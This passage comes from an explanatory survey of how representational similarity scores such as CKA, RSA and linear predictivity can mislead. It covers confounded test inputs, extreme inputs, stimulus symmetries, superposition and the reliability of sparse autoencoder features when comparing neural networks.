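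The researchers suspected that connections that skip layers made the ResNets favor shape, perhaps because shape requires combining information from a larger area. But adding such connections to the feedforward networks did not change which feature dominated in those networks. The ResNets' preference for shape weakened when the researchers reduced each feature to two classes. When they also added two irrelevant objects to each picture, color and texture explained more variance than shape. The same architecture can therefore favor different features depending on what else is in the picture. Compared with single-feature networks, ResNets trained on all three features might look like shape networks in one experiment and like color networks in the other.

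Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can also change which feature dominates. Without dropout, the easy feature dominated with every training method that Lampinen and colleagues tried. When they added it, the easy feature still accounted for more variance in networks trained with plain gradient descent, but networks trained with Adam ended up slightly favoring the hard feature at moderate dropout rates. This reversal appeared only at the very end of training, after a stage when the networks were already 90 to 95% accurate on the hard feature but the easy one still dominated. Transformers trained on letter sequences kept their usual preferences with dropout, even at over 99% accuracy.

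Large models rarely train until they stop changing, so the researchers expect them to resemble networks in the earlier stages of training, when easy features dominate. That is plausible, but the experiments used small networks and artificial data. The 2025 paper's claim that the effect generally persists under dropout is also slightly too strong, given the results with Adam.

Some other settings changed only the size of the gap. It was larger in deeper feedforward networks and in those with smaller starting weights, and slightly smaller with tanh than with leaky ReLU neurons. Layer width made little difference. In pictures with several objects, features of one object had more variance in the final pooling layer than relations between two objects did, but the difference had almost vanished one stage later, so the choice of layer to compare can matter as much as the choice of networks.

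### Is the score wrong?

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-task network and the easy-only network look similar because some of their computations are similar. A high score in this setting is good evidence that the networks share a feature, but poor evidence that they share all their features or the ones a researcher cares about. The same applies to the reported convergence among large models, which could in principle be mostly convergence on easy features.

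One might also object to calling the uneven variance a bias, since it has real effects on the network. The intervention showed that a feature with more variance is harder to disrupt, and such a feature also influences later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the representations of a network that had learned both features, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When the features were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on both about equally, but as predictivity rose, they relied increasingly on the easy one. The 2025 paper partly accepts the objection but argues that the bias is in the conclusions people draw. Variance does measure something about a feature, but researchers will go wrong if they treat it as the feature's importance to the current task.

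### Whether another score would help

Weighting features by something other than variance might fix this problem, but according to the 2025 paper, that probably won't be easy. Different scores often lead to the same conclusions, and some that look unrelated are closely connected mathematically. Lampinen and colleagues got much the same results with Euclidean distance and with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance. Scores that match individual neurons still rely on correlations, and in the team's networks even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature mostly responded more to the easy one.

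A score that ignores variance has a different problem, because variance is a crude way to separate signal from noise and the score has nothing to replace it. The last hidden layer in these networks has 64 neurons but feeds only two outputs, so at most two of its 64 dimensions can affect the answers. Suppose two networks computed the same two features but had nothing else in common. A score that gave every dimension equal weight would count the easy and hard features equally, but it would rate the networks' similarity at only 2/64, or about 0.03. Scores based on canonical correlation analysis use equal weights or something close to them, and they did badly at matching layers in Kornblith and colleagues' test.

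The dimensions that matter are those that later layers use, and the activations alone don't identify them. In the last hidden layer, the output weights can identify them, but comparing only those dimensions would largely mean comparing the networks' outputs, which is possible without looking inside the networks. There is no similarly simple way to identify the dimensions that matter in earlier layers.

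Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic about correcting the scores. They observe that RSA and CKA respond to changes that make no difference to the task, such as duplicating neurons. Regression can offset the copies by giving each a smaller weight, but RSA can't. Yamins and Nayebi show that a table of similarities splits into a core that reflects the task and a remainder due to duplication and similar changes. The remainder can dominate the raw score and make two networks with the same function appear arbitrarily different. They describe several ways to remove it, a process they call canonicalization.

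If such a correction also equalized the scale of the two features in the multi-task network, that network would score 0.71 with both the easy-only and the hard-only network, as one would want. But equalizing the scales is safe only after the irrelevant dimensions are removed. The theory covers networks that have no redundant parts and tasks hard enough to use nearly every neuron, while the toy networks had 64 neurons for two binary answers. The correction is therefore most trustworthy in networks quite unlike those where Lampinen and colleagues found the problem.

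The choice of score also matters more in practice than the 2025 paper's remarks about agreement might suggest. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of scores across a collection of models by Soni and colleagues (2024). Scores from ridge regression, a form of linear predictivity that penalizes large weights, correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores, and RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64 with each other. Yamins and Nayebi predict that among networks that perform well on hard tasks, regression will track behavior better than raw RSA or CKA. An earlier study by Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that many of its networks had random filters and performed poorly. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on only well-trained networks.

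## How the choice of test inputs changes the score

A similarity score compares two networks on one set of inputs, and it can change a great deal with different inputs even if neither network changes. The main danger is that two features vary together across the test set, because then a network that relies on one of them responds in the same pattern as a network that relies on the other.

### Red balls and blue boxes

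Suppose network A stores only an object's shape, round or square, and network B stores only its color, red or blue. The test set has 50 pictures of red balls and 50 of blue boxes. Each network responds one way to the balls and another way to the boxes. Their distance tables are proportional, so RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all equal 1, although the networks have no feature in common.

If half the balls and half the boxes change color, the scores fall to about 0. In between, the scores depend on the correlation $r$ between shape and color over the test set. When each shape and each color appears in half the pictures, CKA and linear predictivity both equal $r^2$, and RSA is very close to $r^2$.

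| Share of pictures showing a red ball or a blue box | Correlation of shape and color | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A few exceptions in the test set are therefore not enough. With one in every ten pictures, the score is still 0.64, close to what Hermann and Lampinen measured for two networks that had both learned shape. Their pictures avoid this problem because every shape appears in every color and texture, but a set of photographs may not include every combination.

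With many categories, a coincidence of this kind requires both that the two features identify the category and that the distances between categories also match. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their example, one system responds to how surfaces reflect light and another to overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems produce similar distance tables.

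### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues first demonstrate the effect with points in a plane. The similarity of two inputs depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other. The systems' similarity tables are highly correlated for two clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1). The correlation is low for clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin.

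They then trained copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One network learned from ordinary pictures, and three groups of networks learned from pictures in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. The networks in these three groups classified perfectly when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was missing, while the network trained on ordinary pictures did not use the pixel.

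The groups differed in where the pixels were. For the first group, the researchers searched for ten positions whose distances from one another had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between the ten classes. If the ordinary network represented cats and dogs similarly, the cat pixel was close to the dog pixel. The correlation was near zero for the second group and negative for the third.

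On test pictures with the pixel, the first group's RSA scores with the ordinary network were about as high as those between two ordinary networks. The other groups scored much lower, and without the pixel all three scored low. Every network started from weights trained on ImageNet, but only the first group scored high, so ordinary features kept from that training probably don't explain its scores. The test used only the five most typical pictures of each class, which presumably made the differences between classes stand out more than a random sample would.

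Networks trained from scratch to rely on a small patch also matched activity in macaque visual cortex as closely as an ImageNet-trained network did, provided the patch positions mirrored the recorded distances between categories.

In these experiments the researchers fitted the pixels to the result they wanted, and no ordinary dataset is built that way. In their last experiment, which needed less fitting, they placed the pixels by hand according to an obvious hierarchy, with animate categories near each other and faces closer to each other than to bodies. These networks matched human brain recordings for 92 pictures as well as a network trained on natural images did. When the pixels were placed at random, the score was significantly lower. Many real features follow a similar hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in shape, color and texture.

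Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that it is possible, and the last one makes it plausible. They concede that the experiments don't show that such confounds produced any published result.

If a representation is defined as a pattern of similarities, then whether two networks represent things alike depends on the test pictures. Networks with matching similarity tables would count as representing the inputs alike, but they would no longer count once someone changed the pictures.

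### Whether scores carry over to other datasets

Changing the images moderately changes the similarity scores between large pretrained models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset. The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

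Pairs of networks that are relatively similar on one dataset are usually relatively similar on another. But a correlation of 0.756 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, and it is unaffected by any shift that raises or lowers all the scores together. The paper's conclusion that similarities "rarely transfer" describes the individual scores better than their order. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave orderings of the pairs unlike those from almost any other dataset.

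The training objective affected how consistent similarities were across test datasets more than architecture or model size did. Self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels, had the most consistent similarities. The least consistent pairs combined a supervised classifier with an image–text model, which learns from pictures and their captions. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, which makes the features less useful on other pictures. They also suggest that self-supervised models may be more consistent because the layer they compared in those models is further removed from the training task. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, since only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets.

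The relation between similarity and accuracy changed with the dataset too. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, but on datasets limited to one kind of object, none did.

### A few extreme inputs

A single input can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a table of activations, copy it, and move some of the inputs in the copy a long way in one direction. If only input $k$ moves, their theorem says that linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

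$$\frac{\lVert x_k\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{D}}{n-1},$$

where $x_i$ is the centered activation pattern for input $i$, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. ($D$ is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares.) With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and a typical input, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 patterns are identical. The reason is CKA's weighting by variance. The distant input creates a huge principal component in the copy that separates this input from all the rest, and the original has nothing comparable.

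Davari and colleagues found that the input has to move very far to have this effect in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Moving a whole class had a similar effect at much smaller distances. They chose a direction that kept the classes separable, so the same linear classifier sorted over 90% of the pictures correctly before and after the move, but CKA still fell to nearly 0.

Extreme inputs can also raise the score. If both networks place the same input far from all the others, that input dominates both tables and CKA approaches 1, however the networks arrange the rest. Davari and colleagues cite a naturally occurring case from Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who traced the high CKA between late layers of very large networks to a few dominant data points. Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to make its layers look alike under CKA, which lowered its accuracy by about half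 a percentage point. The retraining moved part of one class away from everything else, although the training objective did not specify this.

One response is to compare the order of the similarities instead of their sizes, which limits the influence of any one input. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes scores of this kind and proves bounds on how much extreme inputs can change them. These bounds depend only on the proportion of extreme inputs. Such scores are probably also less sensitive to rare features, because a feature present in only 1% of the inputs can look like a handful of outliers.

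Using too few test inputs can also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) discusses how CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random activations when there are many more neurons than inputs. In a layer that wide, random activation patterns for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so every network's table of inner products looks like the same diagonal matrix. For independent random activations with $p$ neurons in each network and $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 1,000 neurons, that is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000 inputs. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect.

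### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

The similarity between inputs can make even untrained networks score high, and Cui and colleagues try to correct for this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compute a similarity table $K_0$ from the raw inputs and replace each network's table $K$ with

$$K' = K - \alpha K_0,$$

where a regression chooses $\alpha$, separately for each network, to make the remainder as small as possible. They then compute the score from the remainders. For CKA they first remove any negative eigenvalues, because CKA needs tables that could have come from inner products.

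In the paper's opening example, the first layers of two ResNets with heavily randomized weights had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures. A pretrained ResNet and its fine-tuned version scored 0.95. The correction lowered the first score to 0.43 and the second to 0.72.

A larger test used the scores to distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. The correction raised the share of trained pairs that stood out, averaged over all the blocks of layers, from 24% to 50% with CKA and from 2% to 25% with RSA. In the deeper half of the network, no score could distinguish trained pairs from random ones, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues also used similarity to predict which networks would be about equally accurate on distorted pictures, where the correction raised the rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

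They expect the correction to help most when a comparison involves several kinds of data, and to change little when all the networks share one dataset. The correction assumes that the similarity between inputs adds to whatever the network contributes, which is less plausible in deep layers.

The correction doesn't solve the problem of the red balls. Networks A and B have proportional tables on that test set, and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of $K_0$ from each table leaves remainders that are also proportional, so the CKA stays at 1.

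### Inputs with a symmetry

Inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider a network that has to reproduce its input, a direction on a circle, with all directions equally common. Four ReLU neurons are enough. Each responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the task doesn't determine where the first one points.

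Suppose one network's neurons prefer directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, another's prefer 45, 135, 225 and 315, and the test inputs are the first network's four preferred directions. In the first network, each input activates one neuron, so the inner product between any two inputs is 0. In the second, each input activates two neurons at 0.71. Neighboring inputs share one of these neurons, so their inner product is 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly from either network, but the CKA between them is 0.82.

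That is the lowest CKA possible in this example, so the effect is modest. It also shrinks as neurons are added, if each still responds to half the circle. As a fraction of an input's similarity with itself, the similarity between neighboring test inputs can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But adding neurons doesn't always shrink the effect. In networks with 15 hidden neurons, noisy gradient descent sometimes aligned them all along four directions, and a penalty on activity left only four active.

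Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Two networks had lower CKA the further apart their preferred rotations were (correlation −0.91). A network's reconstruction error had no clear relation to its preferred rotations.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the research question, because a researcher may want to know that the first four-neuron network keeps the test directions separate and the second mixes them. The equivalence also holds only for tasks that treat all rotations alike, and recognizing everyday photographs is probably not one of them.

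The paper suggests using a score that is unaffected by the symmetry, but it doesn't supply one. Designing such a score would generally require knowing the space of possible inputs, and the most promising recent methods need a complete description of the input distribution. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that Cui and colleagues' correction does not generally remove the effect. Different test inputs can hide the effect without accounting for it, because two directions close enough to activate the same neurons have the same similarity in both networks.

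### What better inputs can repair

When two features coincide perfectly in a test set, no score computed from that set can distinguish a network that detects one from a network that detects the other. For example, if every ball is red and every box is blue, the activations of a shape network and a color network follow the same pattern. A researcher who suspects this only needs to add blue balls and red boxes to tell the networks apart.

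Knowing the features also helps when an easy one dominates the score, because the test inputs can be chosen to hold it constant. The multi-task network whose easy feature has ten times the variance of its hard one has a CKA of only 0.10 with a hard-only network. If all the test inputs have the same value of the easy feature, only the hard feature varies, and the CKA rises to 1. An easy-only network's activations would not vary at all on these inputs, so it could not be compared. Trained networks would not give such exact values, because other things vary in their layers too, but the easy feature would no longer hide the hard feature they share.

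Nobody has a complete list of the features to vary or hold constant in photographs and text. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider range of datasets and using "controversial" stimuli, inputs on which models make contrasting predictions. Searching for disagreements doesn't require a list of features, so it can expose a confound that nobody suspected. Finding no disagreements is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed the inputs that matter.

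Better inputs also can't fix a misleading score that has some other cause. The two tiny XOR networks had a CKA of only 0.2, even though their test set contained every possible input.

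## How networks with the same features can score low

The two tiny XOR networks scored low partly because their hidden layers held different intermediate features. Two networks can also score low when their layers contain exactly the same features, because of superposition. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space, and the features can overlap differently in each network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects similarity scores.

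### Four features in two neurons

Suppose a network has to record whether a picture contains a dog, a boat, a clock or a bridge, but has only two neurons for the four features. Each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. Networks A and B pair the features differently:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | dog − boat | dog − clock |
| Neuron 2 | clock − bridge | boat − bridge |

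In network A, a positive activation of neuron 1 means a dog and a negative one means a boat. This encoding fails only when a picture contains both, because their contributions to the activation cancel. If each object independently appears in 5% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 400.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate how well one can read two features from a shared neuron in this way. If each feature is present with probability $p$, a readout that treats positive and negative activations separately recovers a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 95% at $p=0.05$ and 99% at $p=0.01$. A linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. A linear readout's failure to recover a feature well therefore doesn't show that the network lacks it.

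The scheme depends on sparsity: few features can be present at once. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, extends the scheme to larger layers. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are present in any input, a random encoding needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$. For 1,000 features with 8 present at a time, that expression is about 39.

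### Why the scores depend on the encoder

Liu and colleagues write the features of an input as a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, and a layer's activations as $y = Az$. The encoder matrix $A$ has a row for each of the $m$ neurons and a column for each feature, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Two networks with the same features have the same $z$ but may have different encoders, $A_a$ and $A_b$.

Within one network, the inner product between the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$ is

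$$y_i^{\mathsf T}y_j = (Az_i)^{\mathsf T}(Az_j) = z_i^{\mathsf T}G\,z_j,$$

where $G$ stands for the product $A^{\mathsf T}A$. This matrix has a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each feature's direction, and the other entries measure how much the directions of two features overlap. If all the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the table of inner products would simply compare the features. With more features than neurons, some directions must overlap.

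If the columns of $Z$ hold the features of all $N$ inputs, the numerator of CKA, which sums the products of matching entries in the two networks' tables, is

$$\sum_{i,j}(z_i^{\mathsf T}G_az_j)(z_i^{\mathsf T}G_bz_j) = \mathrm{Tr}(G_a\,ZZ^{\mathsf T}\,G_b\,ZZ^{\mathsf T}),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Now assume that the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. For many inputs, $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ is then close to $N$ times the identity matrix, and the sum becomes $N^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$. After normalization,

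$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

This expression contains the two encoders but no feature values. Liu and colleagues derive the same one for a version of RSA that correlates inner products instead of distances.

In the picture example, both matrices have 1s on the diagonal. $G_a$ also has −1 for dog with boat and for clock with bridge, while $G_b$ has −1 for dog with clock and for boat with bridge. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4, because only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both matrices. Doing the same with either matrix and itself gives 8. The CKA is therefore 4/8, or 0.5, even though both networks store the same four features. Linear predictivity is also 0.5.

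The score falls only when the networks differ in which features overlap or in how much they overlap. Spreading the features over different neurons does not lower the score, because a rotation leaves $G$ unchanged.

### The expected score for unrelated encoders

To see how low the score can go, Liu and colleagues consider two encoders whose entries are all independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ equals $\lVert A_bA_a^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squares of $m^2$ entries. Each entry adds up $n$ independent products with variance $\sigma^4$, so its expected square is $n\sigma^4$ and the expected total is $m^2n\sigma^4$. If the random numbers are normally distributed, the expected value of $\mathrm{Tr}(G^2)$ is $mn(m+n+1)\sigma^4$. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate score:

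$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m}{m+n+1} \approx \frac{m}{n} \quad\text{when } m \text{ is much smaller than } n.$$

For linear predictivity the expected score is $m/n$ at any width up to $n$, because $m$ random directions capture that share of the variance on average. With 1,000 shared features, the scores are:

| Neurons in each network | CKA | Linear predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
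| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues simulated 200 random pairs of encoders at each width, with $n = 1{,}000$ features and $k$ of them present at a time, for $k$ between 2 and 64. The results closely matched their formulas. When $k = 8$, 100 neurons is more than twice $k\ln(n/k)$, though the exact threshold for recovering the features may differ by a constant factor. It should therefore usually be possible to recover the features from either network, yet the two networks have a CKA of only 0.09.

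The last row of the table shows that scores can be low even without superposition. With 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, nothing is compressed, and each network predicts the other perfectly. The CKA is still only 0.5 because random encoders stretch some directions more than others.

### When partial overlap scores higher than full overlap

Networks that share only some of their features can even score higher than networks that share all of them. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each, 70% to 100% of them shared. They fixed the first network's width at $3k\ln(n/k)$ and varied the second's from $k\ln(n/k)$ to $3k\ln(n/k)$. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had a narrower second network.

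For example, suppose 50 of each network's 1,000 features are present at a time, so $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 150. The calculation above then gives an expected CKA of 0.20 for two networks with identical features, one with 450 neurons and the other with 150. It gives 0.22 for two networks with 450 neurons each that share only 70% of their features.

This reversal occurs only when the amounts of compression differ. Among pairs of networks with the same widths and the same number of features per network, those that share more features have higher expected scores. So the problem is most serious when researchers compare networks of different sizes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why larger models tend to score higher.

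### How trained networks may differ from this model

The low scores depend partly on the assumption that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise, the expected CKA for random encoders is roughly $m/(m+D+1)$, where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions of the features, defined as in Davari and colleagues' theorem. Suppose one of the 1,000 features accounts for 20% of the total variance and the others share the rest equally. Then $D$ is about 25, and two networks with 100 neurons have an expected CKA of about 0.8 instead of 0.09. Correlations between features also reduce $D$. Superposition can therefore lower CKA a lot only when the variance isn't dominated by a few features, but in many trained networks it is dominated by the easy ones.

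The second assumption is that the encoders are unrelated. Networks trained on the same data by the same method may well arrange their features in similar ways, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the largest principal components of such networks were similar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not cover these networks. They also mention a counterexample from neuroscience, where some prominent features, such as faces, seem to have dedicated neurons across individuals and species.

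Some evidence suggests that training can produce different arrangements of the same features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different random starts to store 64 features, each present 10% of the time, in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They then compared how each neuron combined the features that both networks had stored. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. But this comparison is sensitive to rotation, so it doesn't show that RSA or CKA scores would be low.

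### Comparing recovered features

If superposition hides shared features, researchers can try to recover the features first and then compare them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to represent activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations into one number per entry. A common type, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A linear decoder then reconstructs the activations by multiplying each active entry's direction by its number and adding the results.

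In the picture example, splitting each neuron into its positive and negative parts gives four entries per network. These match the four objects unless two objects that share a neuron appear together. When each object is in 5% of pictures, the CKA between the two networks' entries is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for their neurons, and it approaches 1 as the objects become rarer.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated networks with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were present at a time. They first trained encoders and decoders with access to the true features. With enough neurons for recovery, the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly. Ordinary SAEs, trained only on the activations, came fairly close. However, the researchers set the dictionary size and the number of active entries to the true values, which nobody knows for a real network.

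Longon and colleagues tested real networks, using pairs of ResNet-50s and pairs of vision transformers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. They trained a separate SAE on each network. They first compared the networks by soft matching, which resembles one-to-one matching but can split a neuron between several partners. Replacing neurons with SAE entries raised the score in both transformer layers and in a late ResNet layer, but lowered it in a middle ResNet layer. The researchers suspect that the middle layer's features were already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further.

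Soft matching is also sensitive to rotation. An SAE could raise the score by finding the same directions in two rotated representations, even if neither network had more features than neurons. Linear regression avoids this ambiguity. One network's SAE entries generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But between two ResNets or two transformers, SAE entries predicted each other less well than neurons predicted each other. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, their entries should have predicted each other almost perfectly. Longon and colleagues think that errors in the two SAEs compounded each other.

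### The test on DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues' main evidence from real models comes from DINO, a vision model trained on pictures without labels, and CLIP, an image–text model. They compared 630 pairs of layers on ImageNet pictures, training on 40,000 and testing on another 10,000. For most pairs, one layer's SAE entries predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. One would expect this if both models store features in superposition, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations.

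The two SAEs in each pair were trained jointly, which is a concern because each layer's sparse code had to reconstruct the other layer's activations as well as its own. The training therefore optimized almost exactly what the test measured. The test pictures were new, which rules out simple memorization. But predictions from the raw activations used only a linear regression, while predictions from the SAE also used a nonlinear step trained for that purpose. The dictionaries also had twice as many entries as the layer had neurons, which gave the regression twice as many predictors.

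In principle, these choices could produce the entire gap. Suppose networks A and B each have one neuron. A's activation is $x$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and B's is $|x|$. A linear regression from A to B predicts nothing, so the raw score is 0. An SAE with two entries could store the positive part of $x$ in one and the negative part in the other. These sum to $|x|$, so the score rises to 1. Neither network has more features than neurons, and it is debatable whether they have the same feature, since B discards the sign.

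The share of the measured gap that arose in this way is unknown. The gain was not guaranteed, because the sparse code keeps only 64 active entries and so discards information in the raw activations. Longon and colleagues isolated the effect better by training their SAEs separately and using randomly initialized SAEs to control for the extra entries and the sparsity. The DINO and CLIP test would benefit from a comparison with a nonlinear predictor of the same size that has no sparsity requirement. If it predicted the other layer just as well, there would be little reason to attribute the gain to superposition.

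As a check, Liu and colleagues replaced the target activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The entries again predicted the targets better than raw activations did for most pairs. But the reconstructions are sums of sparse entries by construction, so this result can't show that the real activations have that form.

A smaller concern is that many of the results may compare two layers of a single network, and such results provide no evidence about independently trained networks. There are exactly 630 ways to choose two layers out of 36, which suggests that the comparison covered every pair from both models.

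### Whether autoencoders find the same features twice

The main objection to comparing SAE entries is that SAEs may not recover a network's features reliably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the two SAEs' entries one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

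Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

This makes a low match between two networks hard to interpret. If two SAEs trained on the same network share 42% of their entries, a 42% match between different networks could be about as high as the method allows, even if the networks have identical features.

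Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reliable features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B. One trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reconstructed the activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its entries met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A looser criterion would have been misleading, since in one case both pairings linked an entry for medical topics to one for mathematical expressions and code.

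In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About 52% of dictionary entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and only 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing these unstable entries did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

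The unstable entries differed between runs, but together they covered much the same directions in activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had generic directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each entry for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A plane can be divided into directions in many ways, and each SAE learned a different division.

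The reply suggests that one-to-one matching understates what two SAEs have in common. It also supports comparing the spaces that entries span, or using regression, which doesn't require each entry to have a match. But two networks could use the same plane for different features, so a shared space is weaker evidence of shared features than shared entries are.

Both groups also found that ReLU SAEs, which encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed limit, were more stable than TopK SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of the ReLU SAEs' entries were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any entries were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well. So reproducibility is a useful check on whether an SAE entry reflects something real,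 even if the entry is easy to describe.

### Matching features across language models

The best recent evidence on separately trained language models comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They used four models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. As a comparison for their own method, they trained a separate SAE on each model and paired entries by how strongly their activations correlated over the same text. They then compared the 50 places in the text where each entry was most active. In the median case, 13.5 of the 50 places coincided across models, compared with about 0 expected by chance.

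The models and their SAEs were not trained to match each other, so this is fairly good evidence that the models share some features. But it gives a biased estimate of how many, because the researchers chose the best-correlated partner for each entry. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models, in line with Gerasimov and colleagues' results within one model.

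Ognev and colleagues' own method trains a single dictionary for all four models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. The overlap rises to 31.5 of 50, even when each model selects its active entries independently. But as with DINO and CLIP, the training rewards agreement, because each model's code has to reconstruct the other models' activations. When the researchers removed this requirement in an earlier version of the experiment, the overlap fell from 20 to 10 of 50, and the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70. About half of the overlap in that version therefore depended on joint reconstruction. Liu and colleagues used a different score on different models, but their results may well be similarly inflated.

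In a stronger test, Ognev and colleagues kept the dictionary from adapting to one of the models. They trained it on the other three, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. This setup reconstructed the fourth model's activations about 98% as well as an SAE of its own, and the overlap with the other models was again 31.5. However, the new encoder still learned to use the entries that the other models selected.

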